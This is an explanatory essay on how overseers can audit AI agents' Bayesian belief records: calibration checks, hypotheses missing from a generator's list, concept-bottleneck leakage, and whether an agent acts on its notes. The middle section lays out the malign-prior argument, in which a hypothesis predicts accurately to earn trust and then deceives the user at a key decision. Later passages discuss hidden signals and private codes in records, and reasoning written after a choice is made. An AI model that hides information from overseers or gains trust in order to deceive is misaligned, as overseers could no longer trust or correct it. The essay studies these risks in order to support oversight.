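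His critic in the discussion asked why a Bayesian model should be any more reliable outside its data, since it has no guarantee there either. The answer depends on the prior. If the hypotheses are neural networks and the prior is the usual one, many networks in the posterior will also have learned to tell night from day. An *ensemble*, which averages a handful of separately trained ordinary networks, should then do about as well as the Bayesian model. If some other prior would do better, developers could train an ordinary network to match it.

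Skalse conceded that a Bayesian learner with a neural-network prior would behave much like a large ensemble. He thought an explicitly Bayesian method might still need less computation, support stronger proofs, make it easier to reason about very improbable events, or have a prior that people can read and edit. The critic saw value only in the readable, editable prior, and thought an ensemble of readable predictors would provide most of that value without Bayesian methods. Skalse agreed that the benefits were speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm to analyse.

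The experiments mostly support the critic's point about priors. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) approximated the posterior over a network's connection strengths using an unusually accurate and computationally intensive method. On ordinary test photographs, the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained network. But on heavily pixelated versions, it got 44 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for the conventional network.

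The cause is easiest to see with handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every training image, so they enter the network as zeros and the connections from them don't affect its predictions. The data therefore provide no information about these connections, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each network in the Bayesian average gives them random values, which corrupt the result when noise lights up the corners of a new image. Conventional training pushes unused connections towards zero, so the noise has little effect. Izmailov and colleagues improved the Bayesian networks by designing a prior that keeps such connections small. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, likewise got much better uncertainty estimates from a prior that adapts to the new inputs and increases uncertainty when they lie far from the training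 data.

Cruder approximations sometimes do better than accurate ones. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compares nine approximate Bayesian methods with ordinary training. Sørensen and colleagues trained networks to recognize sleep stages in laboratory mice, then tested them on mice with narcolepsy, on animals from other laboratories and on rats. Averaging over several hypotheses generally improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy in the new conditions, but made little difference in familiar ones. The best methods combined networks from separate training runs, as ensembles do. This result supports Skalse's critic, because Skalse had doubted that ensembles help much in practice. Sørensen and colleagues still regard the general question as unsettled.

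In all of these experiments, the hypotheses were connection strengths, which nobody can read. An explicit-hypothesis system could have the same fault. For example, every red tile so far might have been in a dry room, so that the agent's prediction for a flooded room came entirely from its prior. But an auditor could discover this by comparing the prior with the posterior and seeing that the evidence had not changed it. A readable prior has this benefit even if the system is no better at doubting itself.

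### Checking the calculation

The easiest check is to run the inference again with different random numbers. If the weight on switch is 0.5 in one run and 0.8 in the next, the list is too short. Repeated runs may also show that a variational method settles on switches from one starting point and on traps from another. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run can make the same mistake. In the 51-to-49 example, every successful run would put 100 per cent of the weight on switches.

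*Simulation-based calibration* is more demanding. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, take advantage of the fact that a probabilistic program can generate imaginary data for which the right answer is known. For a numerical quantity, such as the strength of an athlete, it works like this:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
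2. Run the program forwards from that value to produce imaginary observations.
3. Give the system only the observations, and have it draw, say, 99 samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the samples are below the true value.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the inference is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. An overconfident system draws its samples too close together, so the true value often falls outside them and the counts pile up at both ends. The counts pile up in the middle if the system is underconfident, and toward one end if its estimates are consistently too high or too low. The plot can therefore show what kind of error the system makes.

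A system that ignored all evidence and always reported its prior would pass the original method's check. In the tile game it would give switch a weight of 0.3 every time, and the tile would be a switch in 30 per cent of the simulated episodes. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by also checking quantities that depend on the data, such as how well each sample accounts for the observations.

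*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns that checking one quantity at a time can miss errors in how the quantities are related. For example, a system that gave each of the two matching tiles an independent 0.5 chance of being a switch would have the right probability for each tile but the wrong probabilities for the pair. The method also takes a lot of computing because the system has to repeat its inference for every simulated data set, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out. At AutoGP's 35 seconds per series, 1,000 repetitions would take nearly ten hours on one server.

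Passing simulation-based calibration (SBC) shows only that the inference works on average over the situations the prior makes likely, whereas an auditor usually cares about one belief the system holds now. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking that belief by testing the inference conditional on the data the system has observed. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) also uses the simulations to correct the system's ranges, as well as to test them.

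Another way to check a particular belief is to compare it with the result of a slower, more careful method on the same data. AIDE (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) estimates how far apart the two methods' answers are. In one test, the posterior had two peaks and the fast method found only one. A common measure of quality suggested the fast method had nearly reached the right answer, but AIDE detected the missing peak. On average, AIDE's estimate is at least as large as the true gap between the methods, so the check is conservative.

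It is hard to know whether the slow method is right. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka call this "an intrinsically hard problem" and doubt that near-exact inference is feasible for most interesting models. They expect people to build trust in a reference method gradually, starting with simulated data. AIDE also isn't practical for *Markov chain* methods, a widely used family that explores the posterior through a long series of small random changes.

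None of these checks would detect the problem in the coin example. Simulation-based calibration would simulate coins that land heads 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and the system would identify them correctly. Talts and colleagues state that their method tests only the computation, and they recommend separate tests of how well the model predicts real data.

### Comparing confidence with outcomes

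The most direct of these tests is to collect the system's predictions and see how often they come true. A system is *calibrated* if the things it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80 per cent of the time. Checking calibration can reveal both bad assumptions and bad arithmetic, but it requires many outcomes from conditions like those the overseer cares about. If a system gives each of 100 actions a 1 per cent chance of causing harm and the true figure is 2 per cent, the overseer should expect two accidents instead of one, which is far too small a difference to show that the system's probabilities are wrong.

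Overseers can apply this test to an end-to-end network just as easily. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to answer several sets of questions and state their confidence in their answers. On average the models were 88 per cent confident and 79 per cent correct. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

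One set of questions had known probabilities, taken from US life tables. The models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated the chance that the guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They put the chance of being right to within one year at 34 per cent on average, when the true figure was about 10 per cent. Over the whole set, however, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 4 percentage points for the five models that reason at length before answering, compared with 15 points for the other six. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones.

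Small models can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Training can reduce this overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had been confidently wrong learned to be uncertain when it was wrong, without losing reasoning accuracy.

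An overseer who only wants to know how far to trust a system's predictions may therefore do as well with a good network as with a belief record, and better if the record's hypotheses are all wrong. The overseer can also ask a network the same question repeatedly and see whether its confidence changes. But simulation-based calibration and AIDE have no direct equivalent for networks, because a network has no explicit prior and likelihoods from which its confidence should follow. The life-table questions can be checked against correct answers from an outside source, but they cover only one subject.

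When an explicit-hypothesis system gives a wrong probability, an engineer can rerun the inference with more particles. If the weights change, the calculation was at fault, and if they stay the same after a careful check, the engineer can start examining the assumptions. When a network gives 34 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the engineer can retrain it to give lower numbers without learning whether the error was about how long people live or how narrow a two-year window is.

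## Where do the hypotheses come from, and can that be inspected?

Rerunning an inference with more particles tests the weights on a list of hypotheses, but not whether the right hypotheses are on the list. The designer of the tile agent wrote its three rules by hand. In most recent systems, the hypotheses come from a *hypothesis generator*, which is a language model or another network. Any hypothesis it never proposes has a weight of zero, whatever the evidence.

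Suppose the tile agent's list lacks a fourth rule, timer, under which the tile does nothing and the door opens on its own every few seconds. Adding it narrows "no effect" to rooms without a timer. A door on a timer would very probably open just after the agent stepped on the tile, so timer gets a likelihood of 0.9. We give it a prior of 0.2 and multiply the other priors by 0.8 so that the total is still 1.

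| Rule | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior without timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Switch | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| No effect | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Timer | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.44 | not listed |

The weight on switch falls from 0.62 to 0.35, and timer leads with 0.44. The best plan also changes, from standing on the tile to waiting at the far door. The auditor could not have learned this from the original record, because its labels were accurate, its arithmetic was right, and its three rules together gave the observation an unremarkable probability of 0.29. The gap widens after a second opening, when switch rises to 0.82 in the three-rule record but has only 0.32 with timer on the list.

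The omission doesn't change the relative probabilities of the listed rules. Switch is 3.6 times as probable as key on both lists. An auditor can therefore use the short record to tell which of its rules is most probable, but not how probable any of them is.

### What a posterior means when the list is incomplete

Statisticians have disagreed about whether it is enough to compare the listed hypotheses with each other. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard argued that posteriors conditional on the list aren't enough for applications. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring. He said a posterior only gives the probabilities "among the hypotheses that have been suggested", and if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Barnard's concern still applies to someone overseeing an AI agent, because the agent acts today on the hypotheses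 it already has.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states that none of the explicit hypotheses is true. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turns this into a formal theory and illustrates it with a food inspector. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes carry salmonella in kitchens that take precautions, and 20 per cent in kitchens that don't. She tests five dishes from one kitchen, and all five are positive. If she considered the two hypotheses equally probable before the tests, the hypothesis that the kitchen doesn't take precautions is now more than three million times as probable as the hypothesis that it does.

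But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about three times in 10,000. So the inspector considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always turn positive. If she gives it a prior of 1 per cent, its posterior is about 98 per cent. Bayes's rule could not have produced this hypothesis, because it has no step for adding one. Wenmackers and Romeijn add such a step, in which the new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all and the probabilities of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another.

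Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a similar economic theory for people who become aware of new actions and consequences. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in a comment also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, show that even with stable ratios, the theory allows any reversal of preference between the available actions once a person learns of new consequences. An overseer who has checked what an agent does with its present list of hypotheses may therefore learn little about what it will do with a longer one.

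The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that he accepts that today's theories are better confirmed than any rival scientists have produced. He worries instead about *unconceived alternatives*, theories that the same evidence would support about as well but that nobody has thought of yet, and he draws his evidence from the history of science. Philip Kitcher answers worries about unknown rivals with "give us a rival explanation", and then scientists will consider whether it is serious.

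Kitcher's answer suits scientists better than overseers. Scientists can keep testing a theory while they wait for a rival, but an agent may do harm before anyone produces the missing hypothesis. The size of the problem also depends on the subject. A designer could list most of the things a tile in a simple video game can do, but nobody could list most of what can happen in a hospital or a national economy.

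People also have this difficulty. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman note that people reason close to Bayes's rule when someone gives them the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. They propose that this happens because people sample a limited number of hypotheses instead of considering them all. Their model predicts that naming a few members of a category will make the whole category seem more or less probable, depending on how typical those members are. They produced both effects in the same kind of experiment. The evidence only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

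### Which faults can the weights correct?

As in the earlier tile example, importance weights correct for a generator that proposes some hypotheses too often, because the system divides each particle's weight by the probability of proposing it. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, state that this works only if the generator has some chance of proposing every hypothesis with a positive posterior.

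A very small chance of proposing a hypothesis is enough in theory, but in practice it may be little better than no chance. Suppose the generator proposes timer once in a thousand draws, and the system draws 100 particles. About nine records in ten will contain no timer particles. When a single one appears, the system divides 0.18 by 0.001 and gives it a weight of 180, while the other 99 particles together have a weight of about 23. Timer's recorded probability is then about 89 per cent. An auditor would almost never see the correct figure, which is 44 per cent.

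The correction also needs two numbers that may not be available. One is the generator's probability of making each proposal. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses a language model to propose concepts in English and Bayes's rule to weigh them. These probabilities were not available for GPT-4, its strongest generator, so the system removed duplicate proposals and weighted the rest by prior times likelihood. This works well only if the proposals include most of the hypotheses that deserve weight.

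The other number is a prior that doesn't come from the generator. In Chan and Cotterell's system, the language model that proposes programs also supplies the prior, so its initial favouritism becomes the system's starting belief and can't cancel out. *Large Language Bayes*, a method in which a language model writes many statistical models from an informal description, works in the same way. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) discusses the objection that a language model may write one hypothesis in many forms and so give it too much weight. If it wrote the switch rule as "switch", "button" and "pressure plate", the rule would be counted three times. The paper argues that the sampling is still correct, and that the real question is whether the model's habits make a desirable prior. An auditor would find that hard to judge, because nobody wrote the prior down.

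Some generators are easy to inspect. AutoGP draws its formulas from a grammar with a stated probability for each rule, so an auditor can work out how probable any formula was before the data arrived and see which patterns the grammar can't express. But such generators produce a narrower range of hypotheses, which is why many designers have turned to language models.

When a language model proposes the hypotheses, the auditor can ask for a log of every prompt and proposal, including the rejected ones. The log would show which hypotheses the model tends to propose, but not why one is missing. If none of a thousand proposals mentions a timer, the model might never propose one, or it might do so once in ten thousand draws. To find out which, the auditor would have to understand the network itself, which explicit hypotheses were meant to make unnecessary.

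### How much do language models leave out?

Several recent systems use language models to propose rival hypotheses and keep more than one. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) has the model revise its rules as experiments produce new data, and compares this with generating all the candidates at once. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), each hypothesis has an English description and a Python version. The English supplies the prior, since simpler descriptions get more weight, and the code supplies the likelihood. The system keeps a small pool of hypotheses, compares them with the data and randomly revises them. These systems are much closer to the tile agent's table than WorldCoder's single program is, but which hypotheses reach the pool still depends on the language model.

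To measure what a generator misses, researchers need puzzles for which they know every valid answer. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds. In the first, the model is given data on which parts of a system respond when one part is disturbed, and it proposes diagrams of which parts influence which. In the second, it gets a top-down view of a pile of blocks and proposes three-dimensional structures with no floating blocks. In the third, it proposes logical formulas that link the traits of two parents to the trait of their offspring. The researchers asked for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses, then counted the different valid ones.

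On small causal and block puzzles, the best models found nearly all the valid hypotheses. When Chen and colleagues then gave three of these models larger puzzles, the models proposed only valid hypotheses, but many were repeats.

| Model | Share of 160 causal diagrams found | Share of 125 block structures found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 79% |

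An auditor who tested these proposals one at a time would find no fault in any of them, but between a fifth and two-fifths of the possibilities would be missing. These figures alone don't show a strong bias, because the same number of random draws from the full set of valid hypotheses would find about 63 per cent of that set.

The logical formulas provide better evidence of bias. In one set of these puzzles, GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the valid formulas with three or fewer operators, but none of the seven models tested found any of the longer ones. Making the models' output more random did not reliably help. Tripling the number of proposals made little difference for two models and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share by about 10 percentage points.

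Chen and colleagues explain why extra draws can add so few new hypotheses. If a generator puts 99 per cent of its probability on five hypotheses, 1,000 draws will find at most 15 different ones on average, however many valid ones exist. Asking for formulas of each length in turn helped a little. Four of the seven models then found some of the long formulas, and Grok-4 found the most, at 17 per cent. But the overall share found rose for only four models, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 26 to 6 per cent. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may find more.

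Chan and Cotterell's system uses such proposals to try to identify a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs. A language model proposes about 110 programs per problem, and the system groups together those that behave alike on a set of test inputs. It then requests the function's output on whichever input should best separate the groups, discards the programs that got it wrong, and stops when one group has more than half the weight. If too few useful programs remain, it prompts the language model for new ones, including all the examples so far.

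With six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, no proposed program fitted the examples in 13 to 49 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In another 34 to 63 per cent, the system settled on a wrong program. Before any questions were asked, the leading group was right far less often than its weight implied. A wrong group could therefore hold more than half the weight before the right one had appeared among the particles.

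The weighted list still raised accuracy for five of the six models, by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that used the same language model to choose its own questions and decide when to stop. The best result with the list was 42 per cent, against 30 per cent for the agent. Of the two failures, an auditor would easily notice an empty list, but a wrong program with most of the weight would look the same as a right one.

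### A hypothesis that earns trust and then misuses it

A generator could avoid omissions by proposing every possible hypothesis. The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, is a mathematical ideal that does this. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some of these hypotheses would predict well but still be dangerous to trust.

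Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*:

1. Simple physical laws take little code, so some short programs simulate entire universes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough for one that produces intelligent life.
2. The inhabitants of such a universe could work out that someone elsewhere might use their program's output as a prediction.
3. If they wanted influence there, they could arrange for the output to be accurate, and Bayes's rule would increase the program's weight.
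4. When an important decision came, they could produce a false prediction that led the user to do what they wanted.

One objection is that an honest program should be shorter, because a switch to dishonesty takes extra code. Xu answers that the program contains only the laws of its universe. The deception comes from the inhabitants' own reasoning, so it adds nothing to the length.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* disputes the second step. Beings inside a computer program could influence the universal prior, but they couldn't work out how, because no computer can calculate it and so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence the substitute, because a practical method would favour programs that run fast, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. A commenter replied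 that exact simulation isn't necessary, just as an expert who advises a government can guess what will make officials trust him without building a copy of the government.

Cole Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* he accepts that the universal prior has a real flaw, because it doesn't account for the fact that any predictor must run on a computer inside the world it predicts. He also notes that the argument requires another universe that is simple, produces intelligent life fairly early, has a great deal of computing power, and contains beings who care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

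A reply to Wyeth proposes a version that a computer could run, with limits on the length and running time of programs. The predictor's total error is bounded, so no hypothesis can mislead it often. The counterargument is that a hostile hypothesis could predict accurately until an important case, then cause serious harm with a single error. Both points seem right. A limit on total error is reassuring if all mistakes do about the same harm, but much less so if one could be catastrophic.

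Nobody can run the universal prior, and the simulated universes are speculative, but the argument shows an ordinary weakness of Bayesian updating. Bayes's rule changes the relative weight of hypotheses only according to how well they predicted the data, so two hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far, like switch and trap, keep the ratio of their priors even if one will fail badly tomorrow. For example, a language model might write a 4,000-line world model with one faulty line about bridges. Until the agent reaches a bridge, that program will gain weight as fast as a correct one.

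If the hypotheses are readable, an overseer or software that searches code for rare special cases could find the line about bridges before the agent reaches a bridge. This doesn't work if a hypothesis is a large neural network or a short program that calls one.

### Making room for what is missing

One remedy is to reserve some weight for a catch-all, "none of these". Suppose the tile agent reserves 0.2. The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so it has no definite likelihood and the agent can't calculate its posterior. Shimony thought it shouldn't even have a numerical prior, and Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both its prior and its likelihood as unknowns. But a likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, and an auditor can use those limits to calculate a range for the weight on each listed rule. After one opening, the weight on switch is between 0.33 and 0.62, a range that includes the true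 four-rule figure of 0.35.

The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, but it soon becomes too wide to use. After two openings it runs from 0.28 to 0.82, and after 20 it runs from almost 0 to almost 1. It is always possible that a hypothesis not on the list would have predicted the data perfectly. A reserve is therefore more useful as a lasting reason for caution than as a quantity to update. For instance, an agent with a large reserve might have to ask a person before taking any step it can't undo.

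Another option is to use several generators. If three generators each miss the timer hypothesis 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. Language models may not be independent enough for this, because they learn from much the same text. In the *HypoSpace* puzzles, pooling the first attempts of all seven models would still have produced none of the long formulas. A different kind of generator, such as a program that builds hypotheses at random from a grammar, is more likely to produce the ones that language models miss.

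Overseers can also add hypotheses, as with trap earlier, and someone who knows about timers could correct the tile agent in a minute. But research by Dasgupta and colleagues suggests that people who have to come up with hypotheses also consider only a few, and that the examples they are shown affect their judgment. This is another reason for overseers to write down their own ideas before they open the record.

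The fourth remedy is to watch for observations that are improbable under every listed hypothesis, as the food inspector did. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that the hypotheses must have given some other possible result a higher probability. Without this condition, any long series of observations would raise an alarm, because its exact details are improbable. Suppose the agent steps on the tile six times and the door opens each time. Even switch, the rule that predicts this best, gives that result a probability of less than 5 per cent. An overseer could set an alarm at that level and ask the generator for new proposals when it sounds. The alarm would never help the overseer detect the trap, however, because switch predicts the door just as well as trap does.

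The choice of test affects how soon an overseer can detect a missing hypothesis. A system like Chan and Cotterell's picks the questions on which its listed hypotheses disagree, which is efficient if the truth is among them. To check whether it is, the overseer should also try cases where all the listed hypotheses predict the same result. Suppose the agent waits beside the tile without touching it, and no rule on its original list gives the door more than a 0.3 chance of opening at any moment. Three openings in a row would then have a probability of less than 3 per cent under every rule, so the timer's effect would be detectable in half as many observations.

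## Does the belief record drive what the system does?

Adding the timer rule to the tile agent's list helps only if the agent acts on the list. Whether it does depends largely on how the designers connected the list to the part of the system that chooses actions. If a separate network chose every move from the screen alone, an auditor could find no errors in the list and still not know why the agent moved as it did.

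### Three ways to connect a record to an action

| Arrangement | Path of the information | What an auditor learns from the record |
|---|---|---|
| The system computes every action from the record | Observations → record → action | What the system acted on, provided the record carries nothing beyond its plain meaning |
| The record is one input among others | Observations → record → action, and also observations → action | What the system had available, but not whether it used it |
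| The system writes the record after choosing | Observations → choice → record | How the system describes a choice it has already made |

WorldCoder comes close to the first arrangement. Its planner is ordinary code, so an auditor can read it and see what it uses to make a choice.

Agents built on language models often have a belief record that they can use or ignore. The memory system in *Belief Memory* (2026) stores rival conclusions with a probability on each, such as that an online service is permanently down or only temporarily limiting requests, and shows them to the agent. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave agents in a simulated house a hand-built belief about where objects were. Each cupboard or drawer that might hold an object starts with the same probability, which drops to zero if the agent looks inside and doesn't find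 it. The agent can ask where an object probably is. Access to the belief improved performance, so the agents must have used it at least some of the time. But Kumar and colleagues also cite work in which agents with a perfect simulator often failed to consult it or misused its output. An auditor would need a log of the agent's questions to know whether it had consulted the belief.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found signs of the third arrangement in a language model that moved through a maze. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it pick a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the reasoning explicitly stated the choice, and in all but one the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). An auditor who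 read only that statement would usually learn of the choice well after the preference had settled. The earlier reasoning may still have shaped the choice, because the model's moves followed reasoning that the researchers transplanted from other decisions.

### What passes through a named concept

A readable record can carry information that isn't part of its plain meaning, even in the first arrangement, which looks safest. The best evidence comes from *concept bottleneck models*, networks that first score a set of named concepts and then predict a label from the scores alone. A bird classifier might score "black wings" and "hooked beak" before it names a species, and a person can correct a score and see whether the species changes. The second stage of a *soft* model receives probabilities, such as 0.92 for black wings, while that of a *hard* model receives only yes or no.

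*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates the problem using cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, so those concepts can't distinguish them. But suppose the first stage gives cats 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and gives dogs 0.90 and 0.92. A person would read both sets of scores as meaning that the animal has fur and a tail, but the second stage can learn that a higher score for fur means a cat. Researchers call this *leakage*.

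Leakage can occur even when the two stages are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so the second stage should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. A score of 0.03 instead of 0.01 for "is a 4" reflects how much the image looks like a 4, which helps identify the digit.

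In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. Its ranking score was 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every positive case above every negative one. The best possible score using only the true answers to the two named concepts is 0.875, so the model's concept scores also contained information about the third fact.

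Leakage can leave a model with accurate labels and worthless concepts, as Havasi and colleagues found with photographs of 200 bird species:

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained with very little weight on the concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, trained with ten times that weight | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with each concept predicted in the light of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

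When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, the hard models got better at naming the species, but the jointly trained soft models got worse because the correction erased the hidden signal. The last row of the table shows the proposed fix, a hard model that can represent the fact that fur and scales exclude each other. An ordinary hard model can't do this because it predicts each concept separately. The new version is one percentage point less accurate than the best soft model, and on a set of hospital records each pass through the training data took about seven times as long.

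Newer designs lose less accuracy. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, reports that plain hard models were 0.3 to 1.3 points less accurate than soft ones on three sets of photographs. Park's own model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts, was more accurate than both. It sorts images into hidden classes, each a typical combination of concepts. When someone corrects a concept, the model uses Bayes's rule to reweight the classes and update the other concepts. To check for leakage, Park retrained several models on meaningless labels, made by shuffling the concept labels among the images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 1 per cent with 100 kinds of object. Park's model and the plain hard model were right 1 per cent of the time, while a model with continuous scores was right 65 per cent of the time, about as often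 as with the correct labels.

Preventing leakage reduces accuracy much more when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a test of bird classifiers given only 22 concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage classified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly, while one with 500 extra unnamed values reached 73.3 per cent. When the readable hypotheses leave out something useful, a designer of belief records faces the same choice between higher accuracy and keeping out unnamed information.

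A belief record can leak in this way if a trained network reads it. The tile agent's planner multiplies each weight by the value of an outcome, so a change in the fourth decimal place can change the chosen plan only if two plans are almost tied. A network trained to choose moves from the same three weights could learn to use that digit as a signal. Three weights that add up to 1 can form about 50 million lists at four decimal places, but only 66 if the designer rounds them to tenths. Rounding turns 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21 into 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which leaves little room for a hidden signal but also erases the difference between the weights for "key" and "no effect".

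### An agent that sees only its notes

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) force a language model to base its actions on a written belief. The system calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the new observation, and writes an updated belief. In the second, it receives only the instructions and the updated belief, and chooses an action. In the word game Wordle, the belief might list the letters the model has ruled out and record that A is third and R is fourth. The belief is free text, usually without numerical weights, so ABBEL tests the first arrangement more than it tests explicit hypotheses.

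The researchers tried it with three models on five tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. Success fell by up to 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 50 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same model given its full history. All three models have since been superseded. In the tests, they left out information, reasoned wrongly about new observations, or invented observations. Each belief started from the one before, so an error stayed until an observation contradicted it, often after the model had wasted turns.

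In one game of Twenty Questions, the hidden object was a waistcoat. After 15 questions, DeepSeek R1's belief described a strapless bridal top, and Gemini's described a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. Anyone who knew the object could see that both were wrong. Gemini had also kept a numbered fact for each reply, so a reader could trace its mistake to "It has short sleeves," but these notes grew longer than the history they replaced. DeepSeek R1 had kept only its conclusions, which were much shorter but gave no way to trace the mistake.

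Training narrowed the gap between ABBEL and models that see their full history. In a game of guessing a three-character code, Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a small model when its belief matched the exact set of remaining possibilities. It made 9.0 wrong guesses on average, against 9.7 for a model trained with its full history and 10.8 for ABBEL without that reward. A programming task had no exact belief to compare against, so they rewarded beliefs from which the same model could reconstruct the latest observation. Its code passed 48 per cent of tests, against 46 per cent without the reward and 52 per cent with the full history.

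The second kind of reward should worry an auditor a little, because the same model writes and reads the notes, and nothing in the reward favours notes that people can understand. The beliefs the researchers inspected were readable, but free text has far more room for a private code than three rounded weights do. The model also uses general knowledge in every choice. For example, a belief about Wordle doesn't include which English words the model thinks are common, although that affects its next guess.

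### Notes beside a full history

Lidayan and colleagues also ran agents that wrote beliefs but kept their full history. DeepSeek R1 often ignored the written belief and worked everything out again from the history. In one Wordle game, its belief already gave the pattern S_ART, but the model went back through its guesses at length to reach the same pattern. It could do this because the history contained all the information in the belief. As long as the two agree, an auditor can't tell from the agent's behaviour which one it used, and if the auditor edits only the belief, the agent may behave as before.

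Agents can also rely on outdated notes. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small language models move files, some of which were locked. They picked 75 cases in which the agent's notes correctly recorded a file as unlocked, then announced an event that locked it. The model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases without its notes and in 31 with them. When it could reason before acting, the number fell to 21. The prompt included the full history every time. Giving the agent an accurate table of the locks did not reproduce the benefit of its own reasoning, so a correct record does not guarantee a correct action. An auditor has to test the agent in the set-up its operators use.

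### Checkpoints by design

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes requiring a model's architecture to include a record that drives its output. A model has *generative interpretability* if it exposes intermediate checkpoints while it computes an answer, people can understand those checkpoints without a separate decoding tool, and the output depends on them, so that changing a checkpoint changes what follows. Yang's example is a customer-service system with a checkpoint for the size of a refund, which the company can inspect and correct before the system pays. Neural networks can still handle the computation between checkpoints.

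Yang wants several checkpoints because a single one, as in a concept bottleneck model, shows only one stage of a long calculation and can't reveal which step caused an error. Making every part readable would reduce a network's capacity, much of which comes from packing many concepts into the same units. Yang argues for this position without experiments, and concedes that nobody has built a set of symbols as broad as a large language model's knowledge and that most existing systems of this kind handle one narrow task.

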